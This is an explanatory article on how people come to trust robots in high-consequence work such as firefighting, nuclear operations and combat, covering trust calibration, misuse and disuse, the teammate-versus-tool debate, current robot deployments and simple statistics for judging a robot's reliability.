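# Trust between people and robots in high-consequence environments

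## Human-robot teams, trust and reliance

A human-robot team is one or more people and one or more physical robots that depend on each other to finish a shared task. Fire services, bomb-disposal units, rescue crews, nuclear operators and armed forces use such teams to send robots where a person might die. As robots take over more of the decisions, the people working with them have to judge how far to trust them. Researchers in robotics, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems) investigate what that judgement rests on, how it goes wrong and how to make it more accurate. The judgement matters most in high-consequence environments, where an error can cause death, grave injury or other severe and irreversible harm.

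A firefighter might enter a smoke-filled building with a tracked rover that carries a thermal camera. She is the operator, the person who directs, supervises or works beside the robot during a mission. The rover drives ahead, finds its own way around debris and marks each room on her tablet's map as "clear" or "person found". Her situation awareness (knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next) comes partly from this map, because she can see very little herself. Her workload is the demand that reading the map, listening to the radio and tracking her air supply place on the same limited attention and memory. The heat and danger cause acute stress, the short-term physical and mental response to a threat or to demands that seem greater than a person can meet.

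Now the rover marks a bedroom clear, and she must walk past the door or open it. If a colleague later finds someone in that bedroom, the discovery is a trust violation, an event that lowers trust. Explaining the miss or adding a new sensor would be an attempt at trust repair, an action meant to restore trust.

### From remote control to autonomous action

The firefighter could run the same rover in several ways. In teleoperation, she steers it directly with a controller. At the other extreme, she names a goal, such as searching the second floor, and the rover plans the route, drives it and classifies the rooms. Variable autonomy lies between these two, with control shifting between person and robot during the task. The rover might drive itself along a corridor, hand control to her at a collapsed stairwell and resume driving on the far side.

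*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 empirical studies of people working with AI, treats variable autonomy as an umbrella term for several designs. In shared control, person and robot carry out one action jointly, as when the firefighter sets the direction and the rover avoids the walls. In a mixed-initiative system, either of them may step in, take control or give it up. The glossary in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) includes a similar term, "flexible autonomy", in which the level of automation can change over time for different functions. A single autonomy score for the whole machine would not show these differences between functions. For example, a rover may navigate entirely alone but need the firefighter to confirm every "person found" report.

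An operator who controls a rover remotely needs to trust its motors and radio link, much as she trusts her breathing apparatus. Once the rover makes decisions for her, she often cannot check one without redoing the work the rover was meant to save. In *Trust in automation*, a review whose definitions much later research adopted, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, and guides people when a machine is too complex for them to understand completely. Professionals in one study that Kargarnovin and colleagues cover worried that an AI system's failures become harder to notice when it works on something other than what the person is attending to.

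### Trust as an attitude under risk

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation that involves both uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a human or a machine that acts on the person's behalf.

Trust, as Lee and See define it, requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. If the smoke has lifted and the firefighter can see the whole bedroom from the doorway, the floor may still give way under her, but she doesn't need to trust the rover's report because it adds nothing to what she sees. If the rover is instead searching a smoke-filled training house for a dummy, she may wonder whether it will succeed, but a wrong guess won't harm her, so her expectation is only a forecast. Lee and See draw the element of vulnerability from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 defined trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable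 to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party.

A safe experiment leaves out much of what the definition of trust requires. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, warns that people report more trust in a robot in artificial situations than they would show where the risk is real. Most studies also measure trust with a questionnaire at the end of the session, so they miss how it changes during the session.

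### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability is the probability that the robot performs a given task correctly under given conditions. A person relies on the robot by following it, delegating to it or leaving it unchecked. The person's trust does not have to match either the robot's reliability or how much they rely on it.

Suppose that in thick smoke the rover detects seven of every ten people in the rooms it searches. The firefighter has only worked with it in light smoke and expects it to find nine. The floor has twenty rooms, and her captain has ordered a hand search of ten, so she leaves the rest to the rover alone. The rover's reliability is 70 per cent, her trust is based on an expected 90 per cent, and she relies on the rover in half the rooms. If one victim is equally likely to be in any room, and a hand search never misses, the team has a 15 per cent chance of missing that victim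 (half of 30 per cent). If the captain withdraws the order and the firefighter leaves all twenty rooms to the rover, that chance doubles to 30 per cent, although her trust and the rover's reliability have not changed.

Lee and See explain such gaps with a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour that can also depend on workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of switching the automation on. A firefighter who is running out of air may leave rooms to a rover even if she thinks it does the job poorly, so an observer cannot conclude from her reliance that she trusts it. Rezaei Khavas raises the same problem with behavioural measures in general, since the researcher has to choose which behaviour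 will represent trust and may choose wrongly.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the robot's real ability in the situation at hand, and the process of improving that match. Overtrust is more trust than the robot's ability warrants, as when a firefighter expects a robot to make nine detections in ten and it makes seven. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less trust than the robot's ability warrants.

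They add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. If the rover's detection rate falls from 95 to 50 per cent as the smoke thickens, but the firefighter's confidence only slips from 90 to 85, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows the robot's individual functions and changes in its ability over time. A person with high functional specificity can trust the rover's map and doubt its victim detector. With high temporal specificity, that person's trust drops as soon as heat blinds the camera. Without resolution and specificity, a crew's trust can match the robot's average performance and still be wrong at most of the doors.

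The standard names for the resulting behaviour come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who wrote about automation in general. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that could have helped. Misuse and disuse are behaviours that may result from the attitudes of overtrust and undertrust, respectively. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

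Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and many of those false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the thing to be detected is. Suppose a rover searches 1,000 rooms, ten of which contain a victim, and its detector flags nine of those ten and only 5 per cent of the empty rooms. The detector will produce nine true alarms and about fifty false ones. A crew that learns to ignore alarms that are wrong five times out of six is responding to its experience, but may still leave someone behind. Parasuraman and Riley also fault managers and designers for what they call abuse, which is automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse among operators who had no say in the design.

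### Capability, predictability and integrity

A firefighter who says she trusts the rover may be thinking of its capability, predictability or integrity. Capability is whether it can do the job, which here is finding people in smoke. Predictability is whether she can anticipate what it will do, including how it will fail. Integrity is whether it follows principles she accepts, such as marking a room "unknown" when its camera can't see into it.

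Theorists classify the bases of trust differently. Lee and See use performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and match these with ability, integrity and benevolence in trust between people. They count predictability as part of performance. Wood's *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) relies on Malle and Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words about trust and found four groups of words. The reliable and capable groups make up performance trust, and the sincere and ethical groups make up moral trust. With machines, people mostly care about performance.

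Distinguishing predictability from capability has practical value. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, summarised by Kargarnovin and colleagues, an update that made an AI system more accurate could lower the joint performance of person and machine, because the system's errors no longer matched what the person had learned to expect. The experiments did not involve robots in danger, but the same mechanism should apply there. A rover that misses people only in very hot rooms may be easier to work with than a slightly better one whose misses follow no pattern.

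Integrity differs from the other criteria because a rover has no motives to be honest or dishonest about, but the operator can judge the priorities that designers have built into it. Wood compares two targeting systems in war. One finds and strikes enemy vehicles very dependably but takes no account of civilians nearby, while the other strikes less dependably because its safeguards restrict it. Wood argues that it is a mistake to rank their trustworthiness on a single scale. Trustworthiness also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone useless and untrustworthy, while a regular unit at war might find the same drone useful and trustworthy.

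It is less clear how much weight people give to integrity in practice. In one study in the 2026 review, signs of ability and benevolence were better than signs of integrity at predicting whether participants complied with an agent's requests. In simulated military decisions, though, participants' trust fell when the AI system acted unethically, for example by harming civilians. Perhaps people attend to a machine's integrity mainly when they face a plainly moral choice.

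### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether an operator should regard such a robot as a teammate or a tool, and a cognitive engineering journal published a set of essays on the question, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). The case for "tool" is that the word "teammate" leads people to expect too much. A human partner says when they have lost sight of a room, notices when a colleague is in trouble, and can answer for a mistake afterwards. A firefighter who expects as much from a rover will skip checks that she ought to make. In *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says that calling AI a "partner" wrongly humanises it and that only its answers matter. A study by Kelly and colleagues, as described by Kargarnovin and colleagues, offers some support. Its participants overestimated their AI teammates,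 assumed that skill at one type of problem implied skill at others, and never fully learned otherwise. However, the study does not show that the word "teammate" caused these expectations.

Defenders of the term "teammate" reply that members of a team must depend on one another but need not be alike or equal in rank. The stock example in a forum discussion of the HFES's *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group*, a body of human factors specialists, is the search-and-rescue dog, which has no human understanding but which nobody calls a tool. In response to the fear that people will lose control, *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) points out that human teams also divide authority unequally, and that researchers on human-robot collaboration generally want a person in charge. Defenders also argue that designing a robot as a teammate requires thinking about how it will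 signal its intentions and fit in with the person's work, both of which are necessary when the robot chooses its own route.

Experiments on treating AI as a teammate have had mixed results. The 2026 review includes a study in which people who trained with AI as a teammate did better in the long run than people who trained with it as a tool, and another in which adding an AI teammate made human teams perform worse. *What's in a Name?* (2026) separates seeing AI as a teammate from presenting it as one, which tend to be confused in this dispute. In its survey of 751 employees, those who already saw their AI system as a teammate were also more accepting of it. In the experiments that followed, presenting AI as a teammate was linked to lower acceptance on some measures, after the researchers controlled for how much of a mind people saw in it. Participants were judging workplace software, with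 no lives at stake.

Wood proposes a middle position, in which the person is like the handler of a working dog. A handler knows the animal through long familiarity, expects it to misbehave sometimes, and remains responsible for letting it off the leash. The comparison suits the firefighter's case fairly well, because it asks for close acquaintance with the robot without assuming that the robot has a conscience. Both camps leave the person in command, so the remaining question is what she will expect of the robot. Calling it a "teammate" is safe only to the extent that it can do what a teammate would. A captain should not introduce a rover as a partner if it cannot detect when its own camera is blinded. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found a similar gap in the American armed forces, which wanted machines as trusted partners when intelligent systems were still largely tools.

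### What a physical robot adds

A robot's wrong decision can have physical consequences even when the person disagrees with it, whereas wrong advice on a screen can be rejected before it does any harm. If a rover pushes open a door and lets air into a burning room, or stalls across the only way out, the firefighter has to deal with the result. Rezaei Khavas lists further differences between robots and other automation: they move, so they can injure people nearby; they can work at a distance and get out of control there; and their unfamiliar shapes affect how people initially form trust. Kargarnovin and colleagues add that person and robot must coordinate in space and time as well as exchange information, often over poor communication links.

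Findings about software do not automatically apply to robots, and much of the evidence comes from studies of software. Kargarnovin and colleagues searched for studies of "human-AI teaming" and "human-AI collaboration", so many of the studies they found did not involve a robot. Of the 104 studies, 19 per cent were set in games, 12 per cent in aviation, military and defence work, and 11 per cent in emergency response and public safety. Trust was the main subject of 15 studies. The reviewers did not grade the quality of individual studies because the methods varied too much to apply a single standard. They call for studies that directly compare physical and purely digital systems.

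Rezaei Khavas reports studies in which people trusted a robot more when it was in the room with them than when they saw it on a video display, and followed its instructions more readily, even irrational ones. A firefighter crawling behind the rover may therefore follow it where a colleague watching the same camera feed from the truck would hesitate.

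## What sets high-consequence environments apart

An environment is high-consequence when an error can cause severe harm, regardless of how likely the error is or how hard the robot's job is. A firefighter who follows a robot down the wrong corridor may die, while a warehouse worker who follows one to the wrong shelf loses a minute.

### Consequence, risk and difficulty

American nuclear regulation treats consequence and likelihood separately. eCFR's *Performance requirements*, a federal safety rule for sites that handle nuclear material, defines "high consequence events" by their harm alone, such as a sudden radiation dose of one sievert or more to a worker, or a chemical exposure that could endanger a worker's life. The site must make each such event "highly unlikely" or make its consequences less severe. For lesser harms, such as a quarter of that dose to a worker, "unlikely" is enough.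 The classification also depends on who is hurt, so a chemical exposure that could cause irreversible illness is a high-consequence event if it reaches someone outside the controlled area, but only an intermediate one if it affects a worker.

Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A delivery robot that ruins a £50 parcel once in every 100 trips costs its owner an average of 50 pence a trip. A robot that carries drums of chemicals and causes a fatal leak once in ten million trips has the same average cost if the plant's accountants value a death at £5 million. The risks are equal by this measure, but staff will see the parcel robot fail within weeks and learn how far to trust it. They will probably never see the chemical robot fail, and any such failure would kill someone.

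The difficulty of a task also doesn't determine how much harm a failure could do. Folding laundry is hard for a robot, but mistakes harm nobody, while opening a valve may be easy but could flood a tunnel with people in it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the example of poor coordination, which does little harm in a small vacuum cleaner but could hurt someone in a larger robotic assistant. A robot's performance score is therefore not enough to determine how far a person can safely trust it.

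### How the conditions act on trust

People often learn how far to trust a machine by letting it fail when failure does little harm. They can't learn this way on the job where harm is irreversible. *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024), a study of British defence and security staff, quotes a researcher who imagined a system mistakenly reporting that a school bus carried enemy fighters. She said trust would be very hard to rebuild after a strike on that bus.

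People also have to make many of these decisions in seconds. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) describes how time pressure pushes people towards rules of thumb and narrows their attention to the most conspicuous cues. Stress has similar effects, can begin before the deadline, and makes people more committed to their first choice. The paper draws on models in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then acts. Time limits may lower this threshold. A firefighter who would normally want the rover's "clear" mark, a look at the thermal image and a shout into the room may settle for the mark. She then relies on the rover more, although her opinion of it has not changed. This can work out well, because experienced people's rules of thumb are often good.

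Groups under time pressure tend to agree too early, and a person's control over a robot can become nominal. Neerincx and colleagues point out that control depends on when a decision reaches the person and how long they have to think, as well as on who formally makes it. Their six guidelines ask planners to:

- anticipate how the situation will develop;
- shift tasks between people and machines as workload changes;
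- prepare routines in advance;
- adapt the flow of information and the way of working to the time available;
- build trust calibration into the work;
- monitor the team throughout.

The guidelines come from a literature review and two expert workshops, one with 21 participants, so they still need testing in the field.

Damaged or unfamiliar surroundings weaken the evidence people use to decide whether to trust a robot. Factories avoid much of this problem by adapting the surroundings to the robot. NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry publication, calls this the standard approach in robotics but says it is not always practical at nuclear sites. It is impossible in a collapsed building. One of Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's participants, who works with underwater vehicles, said that trust grows when a vehicle repeats the same behaviour in the same kind of environment, and that even slight variations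 reduce trust. Rescue crews rarely get that repetition, so a robot's good record in a training house is weaker evidence for them than it seems.

Communications may also fail. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, describe an experiment in which 22 participants each worked with two rovers in a test area of about 200 square metres. The researchers deliberately interrupted communications in one condition. "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead," one participant said afterwards. The leak was imaginary, so the remark is evidence of how one person pictured the danger, not of how people behave in it. People became more frustrated when a rover stayed close but did not respond. To the person beside it, a robot that has lost its link may look like one that is ignoring them. Weak links also give designers a reason to add autonomy, since a robot that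 is out of contact must either act alone or stop. If it acts alone, the operator has to trust its decisions when she is least able to observe it.

Serious failures may also be too rare for a crew to learn from. Seton Hall Law's *beyond the code* warns that overtrust is especially dangerous in high-consequence environments because operators who have stopped watching closely must respond quickly when a rare error occurs.

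Emergencies can bring together people and robots that have never worked together. Webb and Hunt expect such teams to start with provisional "swift trust". Before they have seen the robot work, people base this trust on things such as a certificate, a stereotype about robots or past dealings with the fire service that supplied it. A firefighter's initial trust may therefore reflect the supplier's reputation more than the robot's ability in smoke.

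In high-consequence environments, people may have to rely on a robot they distrust because the alternatives are worse. An office worker who doubts a program's answer can usually do the calculation by hand. The operator in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) works from a command centre away from the site, and can only let a ground robot carry out the task itself or take over by remote control. If she loses the robot, she may lose the mission. Stopping a robot can also be dangerous. NEI Magazine describes scanners that slow an industrial robot when someone enters a warning zone and halt it when they come closer, but a robot that halts while carrying a wounded soldier across open ground leaves him in danger.

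Legal and moral responsibility raises how much trust a task requires. Webb and Hunt imagine a robot that could either keep watching a target building or help evacuate a civilian, and argue that it should leave the choice to a person. They want teams to write down beforehand who is responsible for what, and when control should move from robot to human. In their examples, a slow rover mapping an empty building might run with full autonomy, while an unreliable drone near civilians should not. The required trust can also change during a mission. If the mapping rover finds a survivor, its operator may need to take over even though her trust in it hasn't changed.

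The trust of commanders and the public matters as well as the operator's. Commanders decide whether to send the robot, often based on reports, and the public may have to live with the result. In the armed forces, people can even be ordered to trust something. An air force veteran who took part in Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's research said, "I trust something because I'm told to." The National Academies noted in 2022 that research had largely neglected how organisations and social relations shape trust in AI systems, so less is known about commanders and bystanders than about operators.

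### How the settings differ

Irreversible harm is possible in all these settings, but they differ in most other ways. The table compares typical cases and includes a factory robot for contrast.

| | Search and rescue | Mine rescue | Nuclear work | Bomb disposal or combat | Surgery | Spaceflight | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Irreversible harm** | Death of victims or crew | Death of miners or rescuers | High radiation dose, lasting contamination | Death of soldiers or civilians | Death or disability of the patient | Loss of crew or spacecraft | Serious injury, but mostly spoiled goods |
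| **Time to decide** | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Often hours or days | Seconds in combat, longer at a bomb | Seconds in a crisis, otherwise minutes | Seconds in docking, days on a planet | Engineers decide in advance |
| **Surroundings** | Damaged, changing | Collapsed, possibly full of gas | Radioactive, but often mapped | Unfamiliar, hostile | Orderly room, varying anatomy | Extreme, partly unexplored | Built around the robot |
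| **Communications** | Weak through rubble | Very weak through rock | Often by cable, hard through shielding | Open to jamming | Reliable within the room | Delay grows with distance | Reliable, wired |
| **Learning from failures** | Few similar incidents | Very few incidents | Few accidents, good mock-ups | Many losses in war, few at bombs | Many operations, few grave failures | Few missions, much simulation | Thousands of repeated cycles |
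| **Crew and robot** | Often new to each other | Often new to each other | Usually trained together | Trained, but units and machines change | Trained together | Long joint training | Work together daily |
| **Fallback** | Send people in | Send people in, at great risk | Usually pause and withdraw | Send a soldier or technician | Surgeon takes over | Often none | Stop the line |
| **Who is responsible** | Incident commander | Mine operator and rescue leader | Site licence holder | Commander, under the laws of war | Surgeon and hospital | Space agency or company | Employer and manufacturer |
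| **Who else must trust it** | Victims and families | Miners and families | Regulators and neighbours | Senior command and civilians | Patient | Astronauts and funders | Nearby workers |

Nuclear work and building fires differ most clearly in the time they allow. A nuclear crew can often send a robot to survey an area, plan the job from its measurements, practise on a mock-up and stop if something looks wrong. In one British project described in NEI Magazine, remote-controlled arms reach through ports as narrow as 150 millimetres into gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle radioactive material. Engineers know a cabinet's dimensions in advance, so operators can find out what the arms do badly before anything is at stake. In a burning house, the fire keeps growing while the crew pauses to think, and nobody can rehearse in that particular building.

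Conditions can vary within an industry. Responders to a nuclear accident can face much the same conditions as a rescue crew, with damaged buildings and no time to practise. In medicine, surgeons usually plan an operation and know the room, while *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025) describes emergency rooms as overcrowded places where staff decide quickly as patients' conditions change. A result from a rehearsed nuclear task may therefore apply poorly to firefighting, even though an error could kill someone in either setting.

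### What robots do in these settings now

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) reported that rescue and nuclear robots were still mostly teleoperated, partly because "high consequence industries" were cautious and distrusted autonomous systems. By late 2026, fire services still drove many of their robots by remote control, while some Ukrainian ground robots were driving themselves near the front line.

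The Los Angeles City Fire Department values its remotely operated robots mainly for keeping crews out of places they might not survive, Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) reported in October. In November, Baker's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) described remote-controlled machines that spray water, clear debris and enter hazardous areas. Ukraine's emergency service helped design the Zmiy Firefighter 2.0, a 1.3-ton robot that can spray water up to 50 metres and carry wounded people. The first version reached rescuers in 2025, according to Zoria's *Ukraine's new 1.3-ton robot firefighter shoots water up to 50 meters* (2026). Such programmes can take a long time to build. New York's fire department needed 14 years to develop its use of drones and ground robots, according to Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026).

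Remote control protects a robot's operator, but it doesn't protect everyone. A firefighter who steers a robot from the street is much safer than one who goes inside, but a person trapped in the building is still in danger and depends on a robot they have never seen.

Ukraine uses ground robots on a much larger scale. They carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, including supply runs, evacuations and combat, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* cites a defence ministry count of more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions for 2026. These totals are evidence that Ukraine relies heavily on the robots, but judging the robots' reliability would also require the number of failed missions.

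A few of these robots now steer themselves. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reported in November that one had driven itself almost 20 kilometres along a route troops had scanned in advance, leaving the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. The scan gives the robot some of the predictability of a factory floor, at least until shelling changes the road. Because people look out for threats, the crew has to trust the robot only to keep to the route.

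*Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (Militarnyi, 2026) reported on 2 December that Ukraine's 429th Achilles brigade and the manufacturer Tencore had tested an autonomous navigation system in combat. The route took 17 hours, according to *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026). Tencore presents the operation as the world's first of its kind, but Katola notes that in an interview published on 11 November the company had called its first combat mission, run in the summer, only "maybe" a world first.

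Armed robots have also attacked without soldiers beside them. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. The account relies on Russian sources, as the headline of Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* shows. The robots reportedly carried grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges. Human operators could still control every robot in such an attack, so the absence of soldiers does not show how much the robots decided for themselves.

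### How defence practitioners describe the stakes

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's study takes its title from an army major with 12 years of service, including time in Afghanistan, who said, "Trust equals less death. It's as simple as that." Over a year, the researchers held ten online interviews, each an hour long, with people connected to a British defence and security organisation. They spoke to officers, a reservist, engineers, analysts and a counter-terrorism police official. Some had operated autonomous systems, and others designed or studied them.

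The researchers sorted what they heard into three levels of trust. Absolute trust means handing a task over without question. Interactional trust is conditional and changes with experience of the system. Self-based trust depends on the person's own skill and ability to take control. Less senior people, mostly in land forces, tended to speak of absolute trust, which the researchers link to training in following orders. Pilots and others who make their own decisions leaned towards self-based trust. Technical and intelligence staff tended to keep testing the system before making up their minds.

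These levels describe ways of talking about trust better than types of people, since the researchers quote the major under all three. He defined trust as being able to rely on someone to do an assigned task, said it comes only through hardship or long training and personal investment, and also described it as "me knowing" that the system works. He was quicker to give up on machines than on people. If a fellow commander repeatedly missed a rendezvous, he would stop trusting him and make contingency plans, but he found technology that failed easier to discard.

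He equates trust with fewer deaths, which makes sense for a system that works, because a moment's hesitation in combat can be fatal. That reasoning fails in the school-bus example, where people die because someone trusted the system. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard conclude that absolute trust is an unworkable goal and that designers should support the other two kinds. Their study can't establish how common each view is, because it had ten interviewees, recruited with the help of a research director inside the organisation. What the interviewees said about trust may also differ from what they do under fire.

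People who knew how a system worked sometimes still expected too much of it. The participant who works with underwater vehicles is a software engineer and knows how they are programmed, but admitted to treating them like a sheepdog with basic intuition. Other participants worried about how a system would fail. A helicopter pilot wanted to know whether its performance would decline gradually, how it would signal a failure, and where the gaps in his own understanding were.

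The air force veteran, who had also worked as a test engineer and regulator, said that a trustworthy system should repeat the same behaviour when given standard inputs. He also wanted users to trust that it will reach the intended outcome, without expecting to predict exactly what it will do. These demands are compatible on a test range, where engineers choose the inputs, but on a mission nobody chooses them, and the operator may have to trust the robot to reach the outcome without knowing how.

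## What operators do not know during a mission

To tell the firefighter whether a bedroom is clear, the rover's thermal camera detects heat from the room, software classifies the image, a radio transmits the result, and her tablet displays it. She then glances at the tablet through her mask. An error at any of these five steps can give her a false belief about the room. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time, which might satisfy an engineer testing each part alone, her belief will be right only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), assuming the errors are independent and never cancel out.

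### From the room to the operator's belief

Some of an operator's uncertainty is about the surroundings. Smoke hides parts of a burning building, and the building changes as it burns. A mark on the map describes a room as it was when the rover observed it. Since then, someone may have crawled into the bedroom, or the floor may have weakened. The mark looks the same after five minutes as it did after five seconds unless the designers add a time to it.

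She also can't be sure of the rover's condition. Soot on the lens can obscure the camera's view. A slipping track can throw off the rover's estimate of how far it has driven, so that it correctly finds one bedroom clear but marks a different one on the map. Someone standing beside the rover might notice either fault, but the firefighter is a floor below and sees only the map.

The software has to turn a thermal image into "clear" or "person found", and she doesn't know how well it can do that in this heat and with this furniture, so she can't be sure that a room marked "clear" is empty. Suppose she gives the bedroom a 10 per cent chance of containing someone before the rover looks, and the rover never raises false alarms. If it detects 95 per cent of people, a "clear" mark lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent. If it detects 70 per cent, the same mark on her tablet lowers the chance only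 to about 3 per cent.

A robot's intentions, in the engineering sense, are its current goal and its planned next actions. If a rover stops at a doorway and reverses, it may be avoiding heat, going back for a fresh battery or following a new order from the captain. The operator would draw a different conclusion about the corridor ahead in each case. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Chen and colleagues in which a robot should convey its goals and actions, the reasoning behind them, and its predictions along with their uncertainty. An operator with very little time may need only the proposed action and its expected result.

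The radio link can delay or lose messages. If no new marks appear on the map, the rover may have found nothing, it may have stopped, or its reports may not be getting through. Designers can have the rover send a regular "still here" signal so that the operator knows when the link has failed, though not what is happening to the rover in the meantime.

Operators can receive a message intact and still find it hard to interpret. *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, draws on interviews with Thai firefighters and on field trials. One coordinator said that automated alerts from drones were sometimes ambiguous, so the team waited for a human pilot to confirm the data before acting. Firefighters in the trials generally found the drones' lights easy to interpret, while audio messages often added to the overload. The paper also describes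 systems that detect a sudden temperature spike but don't clearly signal that a person should take control, so a firefighter may know something is wrong without realizing that she has to deal with it.

Many of these firefighters preferred to hear from a dedicated pilot, who can answer questions and supply context. However, the information then passes through another person, who can be mistaken or busy. Boonyard and colleagues did not compare error rates with and without a dedicated pilot, so the preference is evidence of what crews trust but not of which arrangement is more accurate.

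People also have to pass knowledge to the robot. A neighbour may tell the firefighter that the children probably sleep at the back of the house. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (2025) presents a system with three interfaces, called precision, paint and rank, for giving a robot such uncertain knowledge before it sets out. If the firefighter could enter "back bedroom" but not "probably", the rover would plan its search as if the neighbour's guess were a fact.

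### What another look can settle

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more observation can reduce it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the events themselves, and observation can't remove it. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a household robot. If someone asks the robot to pick up a toy car from under a table and the car is out of view, the uncertainty is epistemic and the robot should move to see more. Delivering a glass to another room involves aleatoric uncertainty, because the robot can't predict exactly where people will walk on the way, however well it has mapped the house.

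Sun and colleagues write about what the robot doesn't know, but the same distinction applies to what its operator doesn't know. Most of the uncertainties in the firefighter's case are partly of each kind.

| The operator is unsure about | More observation could settle | Chance remains in |
|---|---|---|
| **Surroundings** | Whether someone is lying behind the bed | When a burning ceiling will fall |
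| **Robot's condition** | Whether soot covers the lens | When a worn part will break |
| **Its ability here** | How often it misses people in smoke this thick | Whether it will miss the next one |
| **Its intentions** | Which goal it is pursuing | How it will respond to an obstacle that has yet to appear |
| **Messages** | Whether the last command arrived | Which later messages interference will destroy |
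| **Teammates' knowledge** | Whether the captain has seen the alert | What he will be attending to a minute from now |

Whether an event seems random depends on what people can measure. An engineer with sensors in the joists might predict a ceiling collapse that seems random to the fire crew. For a firefighter, the practical question is whether she can get that information before she has to act.

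A second look also helps only if it can fail for a different reason from the first. Suppose the rover misses 30 per cent of people. If it misses them because of random noise in each image, two independent looks will miss only 9 per cent. If it misses them because they are under bedding that blocks the camera, it will still miss 30 per cent after ten looks, and the operator would do better to open the door and shout.

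Sensors can't resolve an unclear instruction either. The person who gave it has to say what she meant. Sun and colleagues call an instruction ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, as "search the back room" does in a house with two back rooms. They call it vague when its boundaries are imprecise, as in "search thoroughly". Researchers often use "uncertainty" and "ambiguity" interchangeably, which Sun and colleagues say makes studies hard to compare.

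### What sixty successes show

People usually learn about a robot's ability by watching it work. Suppose a crew hides a dummy in a room 60 times and a rover finds it every time. The rover's real failure rate could still be well above zero.

If the rover misses each dummy independently with the same probability p, its chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. A rover that misses one dummy in 100 has a 55 per cent chance of a perfect score. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 4.9 per cent. The "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3/n after n successes and no failures, which here gives 3/60, or 5 per cent. Even after a perfect score, the crew can't rule out at the usual 95 per cent standard that the rover misses nearly one person in 20.

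The bound shows how bad the rover might be. For a best estimate of its reliability, r, the crew can use the Beta distribution, a family of curves that describe belief about an unknown probability. The curve Beta(a, b) has a height proportional to rᵃ⁻¹(1 − r)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b). A crew with no information might start from Beta(1, 1), a flat curve called the "uniform prior", which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Each success multiplies the curve by r, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − r. After 60 successes and no failures, the uniform prior becomes Beta(61, 1), with a mean of 61/62, or about 0.984.

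The estimated failure rate is therefore 1.6 per cent. One more success would barely change it, but a miss on the 61st trial would give Beta(61, 2), with a mean of 0.968, and double the estimated failure rate to 3.2 per cent. Belief should change this way under the model's assumptions, but people's trust may change quite differently.

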